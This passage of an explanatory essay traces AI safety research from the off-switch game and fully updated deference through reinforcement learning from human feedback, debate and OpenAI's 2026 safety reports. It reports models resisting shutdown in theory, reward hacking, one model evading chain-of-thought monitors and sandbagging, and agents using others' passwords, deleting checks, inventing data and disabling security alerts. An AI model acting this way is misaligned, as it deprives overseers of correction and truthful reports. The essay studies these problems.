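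Real people make mistakes, so suppose the owner chooses wrongly with probability e. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting without asking only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot's probability that the action is good is p, and p is above one half, it should defer only when e is less than 1 − p, meaning it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, a robot that is 95 per cent sure will overrule anyone it expects to be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

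A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from asking. It gains nothing by asking even if the owner is perfect, and loses if she might make a mistake. Sometimes we would want a machine to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. It would be worrying if a very intelligent machine came to see all of us as no more reliable than toddlers. Even if it were right about our abilities, we would still want to be able to stop it.

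The flat error rate in this example is a simplification, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, someone who errs about 12 per cent of the time when the options differ in value by 10 would err about 45 per cent of the time when they differ by 1. The robot therefore has good reason to defer on important decisions and settle trivial ones itself. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, thought some of the original assumptions were unrealistic and extended the analysis to other beliefs and kinds of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still concludes that if the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants.

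Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no basis for choosing which plan to suggest. A robot that ignores good evidence about its owner will defer more but achieve less, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from.

### When the uncertainty is in the wrong place

The proof that a robot should defer assumes that its programmers have described its uncertainty correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests what happens if they have not. MIRI supported Carey's research.

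Carey's machine chooses between a safe job, worth 1, and a risky job, worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the machine treats each as equally likely, so the risky job is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky job is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky job whatever anyone tells it about θ. Since θ is 1 in half of these cases, the loss of 50 occurs 5 per cent of the time. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

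A shutdown button does not help if the machine can choose whether to obey it. The faulty machine calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and 0 for shutting down, so it continues. It is properly uncertain about θ but treats the formula as certain, so an order to stop can't lead it to conclude that the formula is wrong.

If the programmers force the machine to obey the button, the human can ask for the safe job and press the button whenever the machine starts the risky one. This earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the button if it can. A large reward for shutting down backfires, as it did in MIRI's work. A simple version of utility indifference, Armstrong's compensation for a shutdown, works if avoiding the button leaves the machine slightly worse off. It fails if avoiding the button brings a small gain, for example from using the button's parts for something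 else.

Russell's group had anticipated part of this, and the off-switch paper listed the effects of a wrongly specified model as a subject for future research. In 2017 Smitha Milli and her Berkeley colleagues proposed that a machine should simply obey for a fixed number of steps, then check how well its model of the human predicts the orders it receives. If the predictions are poor, the model is probably wrong. Carey replied that a machine which can detect some kinds of mistake in its model will still resist correction when the model contains other kinds. Designers could try to make the machine consider every possible mistake, but no computer could do the calculations.

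Carey recommended making shutdown depend on one small piece of software that people can check thoroughly. This precaution is sensible and compatible with Russell's principles. Uncertainty could make a machine cooperative most of the time, with forced shutdown as a backup, although designers would still have to stop a faulty machine from bypassing it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, accepts that a machine may still resist correction if it has the wrong kind of uncertainty about the reward.

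### When the machine has learned enough

MIRI's researchers had a more general objection, which they called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain will have less reason to defer as it learns. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on its conclusions and ignore us. If it can foresee this, it may also avoid being shut down, so that it can finish learning and act.

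The robot with the box of letters shows how this might happen. Suppose the owner makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, so that asking her is worth 5. The robot could instead disable its switch, study her diaries until it knows for certain whether she wants the letters, and then do what she wants. If the research reduces the payoff by 0.5, this plan is worth 5.5, so the robot disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this possibility. They called it an important limitation of their game that pressing the switch is the only way for the robot to learn about its objective.

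The owner is better off in this case, because the robot reaches the right answer. Defenders of Russell's approach can therefore answer the objection by saying that a machine's refusal to defer is harmful only if it has learned the wrong thing about what we want, in which case the fault lies in how it learns. A footnote in the off-switch paper adds that even a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack facts that she has. A robot might know exactly how much she values her letters without knowing that they are in the box it is carrying to the bin, so it would still have a reason to listen to her.

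But people want an off switch mainly in case the learning has gone wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates MIRI's argument with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Like Carey's machine, it is uncertain about the wrong thing, since it is unsure only about the colour. We could correct it if it chose green, but no protest would make it doubt that it should make paperclips, because its programmers left no room for that doubt.

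MIRI is right to object that uncertainty doesn't protect against a mistake in the machine's method of learning what people want. Uncertainty may still help a great deal with ordinary mistakes, where the designers have allowed for the right possibilities and the machine has guessed wrongly among them. How reassuring this is depends on whether designers can build a learning method they would trust without an off switch, and in 2017 MIRI's researchers knew of no formal proposal that survived scrutiny.

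### Telling preferences from mistakes

Russell's third principle relies on human behaviour, but people often behave in ways that do not get them what they want, so their behaviour is an ambiguous guide to their preferences. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann argued that this ambiguity is hard to remove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts.

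Owain Evans's example of a smoker who keeps trying to quit shows why it is hard to infer what people want from what they do. The man may want to stop but lack willpower, he may enjoy the drama of giving up, or he may even want to smoke all year and be bad at it. Each theory combines a preference with a way of falling short of it, and each fits his behaviour, so more observations of the same kind would not show which is right. Choosing the simplest theory may even lead to the conclusion Evans wanted to avoid, that the man wants to do exactly what he does.

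One reply is that people solve this problem every day. His sister knows that he wants to stop, partly because he says so and partly because she knows what temptation is like. She relies on assumptions about human nature that she did not get from watching him, and designers could give a machine similar assumptions. This is reasonable, but it means that the machine can't learn everything about our preferences from behaviour alone. Its designers would have to decide what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. A monk and a banker, for example, would disagree about whether working 80 hours a week is a mistake.

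CHAI's researchers have partly addressed the problem by replacing the perfectly rational human with better models of how people act. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve assistance games that also does not require the human to be rational. This method let them study larger problems, in which the human taught the robot and the robot understood the human's actions as teaching.

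### AssistanceZero

For years researchers tested assistance games only on very small problems, with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley, then used a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a player has a plan for a house, and an assistant that cannot see the plan helps build it. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

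A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after several improvements to the method, the assistant built only about 7 per cent of the house. One improvement rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

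AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network estimates which kind of block belongs in each place, what the human will do next, how well the task is going and which action is best. The program uses these estimates to simulate many possible futures and choose an action, then trains the network on the results. In its first tests, it built 27 per cent of the house.

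The assistant also needed a realistic simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight simulated players. Those that only tried to maximise their score built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. Those that only copied people made small errors that added up, so they built too slowly. The best combined copying with planning. Working alone, this kind of player needed 245 actions to build about 90 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero, it needed 179 actions and finished slightly more, and the assistant built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert built about 3 per cent.

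The results were similar with real people, who rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

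This is good evidence that assistance games can work on problems too large for the earlier methods. It is weaker evidence that they are better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method they are supposed to replace. In that method, people compare a system's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero only with the imitation stage that comes before this training. They explained that it is hard to judge single moves in Minecraft, such as whether stepping left was more helpful than climbing.

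The Minecraft experiment also left out the hardest questions about preferences. Each player had a complete plan of the house on the screen, so the researchers knew exactly what the player was trying to do and could learn what human error looks like by seeing every mistake. Nobody has a plan like this for the smoker's life. The player also had no neighbour who wanted a different house. The experiment did not test trade-offs between people, inconsistent values, or terms such as "health" and "death" that nobody can define completely, all of which CHAI planned to study when it opened.

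Laidlaw and colleagues next wanted to apply assistance games to language models. They planned to give one model a task that a person might have and let it play the human, while the assistant tried to find out what the task was and help. At the end, another model would use the full task description to judge whether the assistant had succeeded. The assistant would therefore gain nothing by flattering or deceiving its user, and it would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear instead of guessing.

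For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would have to look for bugs that its user had not noticed. Programming is probably the most promising place to start, since it can be much harder to get faulty code past a test than past a person. For less exact tasks, the assistant might learn to fool the judge instead of the user. The designers would then have to write a task description that covered everything the user cared about, the problem that led Russell to give up fixed objectives.

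## OpenAI's safety research on trained systems

OpenAI's safety researchers mostly study systems that already exist. They look for ways a trained system goes wrong, try to fix them, and check whether the fix still works on a more capable system. They expect their methods to improve as the systems do. MIRI and CHAI started from a theory of how an agent ought to reason or behave, while OpenAI's researchers usually start from a failure they have observed in a trained system.

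OpenAI's best-known early safety agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came out six months after the organisation's launch. It set out five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. Only one of its six authors, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Amodei and Christiano had both joined OpenAI by the following summer.

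They wanted to prevent accidents, in which a designer has some task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They thought discussions of superintelligence often became speculative and imprecise, so they illustrated their problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking**, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. If the robot earns rewards for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.
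- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try different ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift**, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. A cleaning method that works in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

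Programmers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything in the building that the robot might damage. They could penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would try to stop people from changing it too. It would be better to penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it, like the crane in MIRI's work on shutdown.

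Amodei and colleagues also used one of MIRI's examples, the evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio. Soares and Fallenstein had concluded from it that good test results would not be enough. Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many cases of reward hacking, and as a reason to study the problem in simple systems now. The example supports both conclusions, because people discovered the trick only by building and testing the circuit, but nobody can be sure that further tests will reveal other tricks.

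*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to find difficulties that the original categories miss. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by which part of the technical design went wrong. That classification doesn't help much if the design is sound but a manager ignores reports that people are misusing the system.

### Learning from human feedback

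Christiano and Amodei next worked on oversight with a group at DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour they can't define or demonstrate. For example, most of us could tell which of two robots did the better backflip, but very few could write a formula for a good backflip.

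Their method learns the formula from people's choices:

1. The system acts, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. She can also call them equal or say that she can't compare them.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to score each moment, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. The system practises whatever earns a high score from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies more clips, and the cycle continues.

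The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. If two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the rule is

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

For totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same answer. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. If the person picks clip 2, training adjusts the reward model to shrink or reverse the gap.

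People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. This lowers the 73 per cent to 71. It also means the reward model never gives an answer a probability above 95 per cent, so one careless choice affects the scores less.

The researchers tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, without letting the system see the real score. On the robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, it nearly matched systems trained on the real score. Results on the games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were uneven. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro it beat a standard method that learned from the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking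 another car.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but by their account it produced a much less elegant backflip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training a system on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

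When the researchers collected all the human feedback at the start of training, a system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It kept the same rally going indefinitely because the reward model had learned only part of the aim. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

In another case, people were training a robot to grasp an object, and it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. This is the empirical approach at its best, since researchers saw a failure, understood it and fixed it within the same project. But the fix worked because people could see the problem once they had a better view. If a system fooled its judges in a way they never noticed, training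 would reward it for doing so.

### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language models. They published work on training GPT-2 from people's preferences in 2019, on summarising texts in 2020, and on following instructions in 2022. The 2022 work produced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. A robot learning course at UT Austin (2023) taught human feedback as an important step in training such chatbots.

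Earlier language models had learned only to continue a text. Someone who asked one a question might get a list of similar questions, because questions often come in lists. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, and then rank several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

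That result helped make safety research commercially valuable. It also supports Karnofsky's guess that developers would come to treat helpfulness as part of intelligence, at least for systems whose work people can judge.

A problem similar to the robot hand's appeared in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry forum post, traces the flattery to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A user who asks whether to quit his job and sell painted stones may give a thumbs-up to the answer "brilliant idea". His rating reflects how much he enjoyed the answer, which is a poor guide to whether it will help him.

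### Judges who know less than the system

Judging a system's work gets harder as the system improves. A person can compare two backflips in a few seconds, but would need weeks to compare two programs of 100,000 lines each. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed two ways to help people judge systems more capable than they are.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge and each earns a reward only if it wins. For example, the question might be whether a long program is safe to install. One debater says it is. The other points to a single line that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. The judge can't read the whole program, but she can check that line. If the first debater offers an excuse, the second can attack its weakest part, until they are arguing about something simple enough for her to settle.

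They tested a very simple version of debate with a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. The program was right about 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to about 89 per cent.

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. This seems plausible for the stolen passwords, but less so if the fault is spread so thinly through the program that no single line looks suspicious. The honest debater then has no short piece of code to show the judge. Human judges, unlike a program that reads pixels, can also be frightened or charmed, and they may prefer the better speaker.

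Christiano had also developed an idea called iterated amplification, in which the human judge gets AI assistants. She divides a question that is too hard for her into easier ones and gives each to a copy of the current AI. She combines their answers, and developers train a new AI to give the combined answer directly. She then uses copies of the new AI to take on harder questions. To assess a history of a war, for instance, she might ask one copy to check the dates, another to check the casualty figures, and a third to check whether the conclusion follows from the chapters. The copies could also divide their own tasks.

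Some questions don't divide neatly into smaller ones. A reader may have to hold a whole book in mind to notice that the historian is subtly unfair to one side. Errors can also build up from one round to the next. If each new AI kept 99 per cent of the previous one's reliability, only about 60 per cent would be left after 50 rounds. Amplification therefore needs a way to correct errors at each round, and the person at the top may not be able to provide one.

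### Training a machine to shut down

Amodei and colleagues mentioned the shutdown problem only briefly, calling it "an interesting problem in its own right" and referring readers to MIRI's and Berkeley's work. Researchers who use human feedback treat obeying a shutdown order as one more behaviour to train. They can show people records of an agent that stops when told and one that carries on, and reward stopping. If they later catch an agent disabling a stop command, they can add similar cases to its training.

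This gives the agent a disposition to stop, but doesn't prove what it will do in a new situation. Suppose an agent obeys a stop order in all of 10,000 tests. If the tests match real use, we can be fairly confident that it disobeys fewer than about three in 10,000 stop orders. A company whose agents received a million stop orders a year might still face up to 300 refusals. The tests may also differ from real use, especially if the agent can tell when people are testing it.

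MIRI's utility indifference removes an agent's motive to resist its shutdown button, but also its motive to keep the button working. In CHAI's off-switch game, a robot has reason to defer to people if its designers have described its uncertainty correctly. Both results show exactly what follows from their assumptions, but nobody knows how to make a large language model satisfy them. Training works on the models people use and does not require them to maximise expected utility. However, developers who rely on it must judge a model by its past behaviour, even though the situations that worry them most have not happened yet.

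OpenAI relies on a shutdown system as well as the disposition. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes this system, called Control Room, which can halt the output of models in research work within 35 seconds of a stop order. It acts on the computing infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project building its own way to stop them. Control Room resembles the shutdown software that Carey recommended in 2017, but it could not stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers.

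### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", because they depend on people's ability to supervise AI. Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, was now OpenAI's head of alignment. He and Sutskever would lead a new team that aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

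The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. Other AI systems would help judge its work, as in debate and amplification. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

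People would have to trust the automated researcher before it had solved the problem of trusting AI. The best defence of the plan is that they would only have to trust a system of roughly human ability, whose work they could still partly check. This is reasonable for the first such researcher, but less reassuring when thousands of copies are producing results faster than anyone can read them.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to use over four years. This was a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received even the promised amount.

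OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left, according to Longterm Wiki. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The closure is evidence against part of OpenAI's founding argument, because safety researchers at a leading company may work near the best models and the largest computers but still have to compete with its products to use them. It is not evidence that the team's methods would have failed, since the team had less than a quarter of its planned time.

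### What OpenAI says its training can assure

OpenAI's researchers kept looking for failures after the team had gone, with some help from Anthropic, a rival company. In August 2025 the two companies published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Testing by another company is useful because a company that has overlooked some kind of failure in training is likely to overlook it in testing too.

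A clearer example of the approach came in July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When staff began using it, the model misbehaved in ways OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

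Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for explaining in detail what had happened. But he objected that making incidents rarer does not fix a model's tendency to get round its instructions whenever this helps it finish a task. He considered this tendency an early form of instrumental convergence. He is right that patching each known failure could leave the tendency in place. The best evidence against his view would be a model that also behaves well in situations quite unlike those in which its developers had corrected it.

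In September, OpenAI claimed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI checks this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. But the same document reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught. OpenAI stressed that Astra had mostly done these things under instruction. Still, a fall in the number of flags is harder to interpret when the model has also become harder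 to monitor.

Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI had promised not to let monitoring worsen beyond a certain limit, but did not explain how it would define that limit.

By the end of 2026 OpenAI was describing its assurances more modestly. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. OpenAI's plan in *Managing frontier AI risk* does not rely on alignment training alone. It also includes containing models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and watching them closely once staff begin to use them.

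In December OpenAI explained in *How we measure alignment* (2026) how it checks whether the training has worked. It uses standard tests, monitoring during training and use, and "adversarial auditing", in which AI agents try to provoke a model into misbehaving. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes a weakness in each method. Models increasingly recognise standard tests and may behave differently as a result. Audits have caught models using other people's passwords, deleting checks that held up their work, and inventing data without telling the user, but they can't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

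In one unusual case that monitoring caught, a user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent decided that this also applied to security alerts and disabled them. It was trying to follow an instruction, so training it to be more obedient might have made the mistake more likely. This was a small example of a problem Yudkowsky had worried about in 2001, that machines would do what people say instead of what they mean.

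HeadTopics also reports OpenAI's warning that whatever justified trust in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This seriously qualifies the empirical approach, which depends on methods developing along with the systems. Developers can reuse a method that worked last year, but they have to collect new evidence that it works, which may be harder with more capable models.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to look for what it has missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, approves of the choice of organisations but complains that they will have less access than employees,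 although Sam Altman had promised them the same access in September.

Apollo Research, another of the four, is sending a team of six for four months to test whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. The team will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether hard testing can provoke it, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Given OpenAI's findings about Astra, the last question may be the hardest to answer.

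## Publishing research or withholding it

People use "openness" to mean at least four things: publishing papers that explain a developer's methods, releasing code and trained models that others can run, sharing the benefits of the technology, and letting outsiders check the developer's work. A developer can do any of these without the others. When OpenAI agreed in 2026 to let outside organisations test its models, it became more open in the last of these ways, which its founders had not promised in 2015.

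In *Clopen AI*, FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which should be closed. She noted that even people working on AI safety disagreed about this.

### What OpenAI promised

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) quoted this passage the same day. The founders also wanted to build value for everyone. They did not promise to release every trained model or let outsiders inspect their work.

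MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's copy of the announcement both include the word "safely" in the founders' promise to distribute AI widely. The version now on OpenAI's website lacks that word, which was the only one in the sentence that hinted at a reason to withhold anything.

Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduces his message and the replies from court records. Hassabis recommended a blog post on the subject. According to Sutskever's summary for his colleagues, the post argued that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe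 kind.

Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

Musk later sued OpenAI, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune reported. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing Sutskever's email as evidence that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. This is a good answer to Musk, who had agreed to the plan in writing, but a poor one to everybody else. A researcher who joined in spring 2016 because OpenAI shared its work could not have known that its leaders already expected to share less. OpenAI did not tell the public this until it published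 its Charter, 27 months after the email.

### Bostrom's argument about openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) examined the question while OpenAI was still new. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2017. Bostrom usually took "openness" to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

He starts with the benefits of openness. Copying software costs almost nothing, so openness lets more people use what already exists. It probably also speeds up research, although companies may invest less if they can't profit from their discoveries. Companies still have a selfish reason to publish, because talented researchers want to build a reputation. Sutskever's remark about recruitment fits this.

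Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves more easily about the safety of their AI than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about abilities. A program that can't play chess soon loses, but one with a hidden flaw may work well for years. Outsiders might therefore improve safety more than performance.

The main argument against openness is that it makes the race closer. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Suppose the leading team needs six months to add safety controls to a finished AI. It can do this and still finish first if it is a year ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, it must either skip the work or let another team win. A close race also rules out controls that make an AI much slower. Armstrong's race model supports this argument, and Bostrom added that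 having more teams near the front makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

Musk had argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can dominate the rest. Bostrom accepted that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all start from the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw. Spreading powerful AI widely would also be disastrous if it helped people make a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

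Openness can even help a small group win. Suppose an AI requires three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. Her chance of finding all three is one in a thousand. Ten such researchers working together have a 65 per cent chance of finding each idea and a 28 per cent chance of finding all three, so they are 276 times as likely to succeed. But if other people have already published two of the ideas, the ten are only 6.5 times as likely as she is to succeed.

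Bostrom concluded that developers should be open about safety techniques, and generally about their goals and how they govern themselves. He was less sure about code and science. Publishing them early might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so a project could start open and become closed later. This was also Sutskever's plan. But Bostrom noted that if a developer can withdraw its promise of openness at the critical moment, the promise doesn't guarantee anyone a share of the benefits.

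The case for becoming less open later assumes that rivals lack ideas more than they lack computing power. The most capable models now require so much computing power that publishing a method helps Google far more than it helps an individual with little hardware. The case also assumes that the leader would use its extra time for safety. If it used the time to sell more products, secrecy would bring the public all the disadvantages that Bostrom described and very little protection.

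### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

Bostrom had given a more general reason for secrecy in 2011, when he wrote about information hazards, which are true pieces of information whose spread may cause harm. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a clear example, because somebody could use it to make the virus. An idea alone can also be hazardous, since learning that a new kind of bomb is possible may lead a government to try to build one.

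Even a warning can do harm by drawing attention to a danger. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), David Manheim noted that people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent some threats because doing so might give bad actors ideas.

In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further difficulty, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten teams have each made the same discovery, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each team has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one team releases the discovery. With 30 teams, that chance rises to about 79 per cent. The teams may all be careful and well-meaning, but the outcome depends on whichever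 team is most mistaken.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked other scientists not to publish evidence that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and his colleagues in New York then published too.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others think. If a team had to find one other team that agreed before it released anything, the risk in the first example would fall from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. Consultation helps much less if all the teams rely on the same faulty study, because their mistakes are no longer independent.

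Vetoes create the opposite problem. If each of ten reviewers can veto a beneficial discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 40 per cent chance that it stays secret. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to decide together, and secrecy is only sometimes the right decision.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of the institute's results would stay private. MIRI would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

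One reason was that MIRI couldn't tell which of its ideas would help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, and discovering it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable anyone to write a program that recognises cats, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that do. MIRI should publish its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing ideas like probability theory might speed up dangerous research, and it could take years to find out which kind they were.

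Researchers who worried about this were also censoring their own thoughts. MIRI found that they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares did not think outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced these to a few equations, and Soares thought most scientists could wait for those.

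MIRI expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and it would lose chances to work with others on the same problems. Soares still predicted that MIRI's work would go significantly faster overall.

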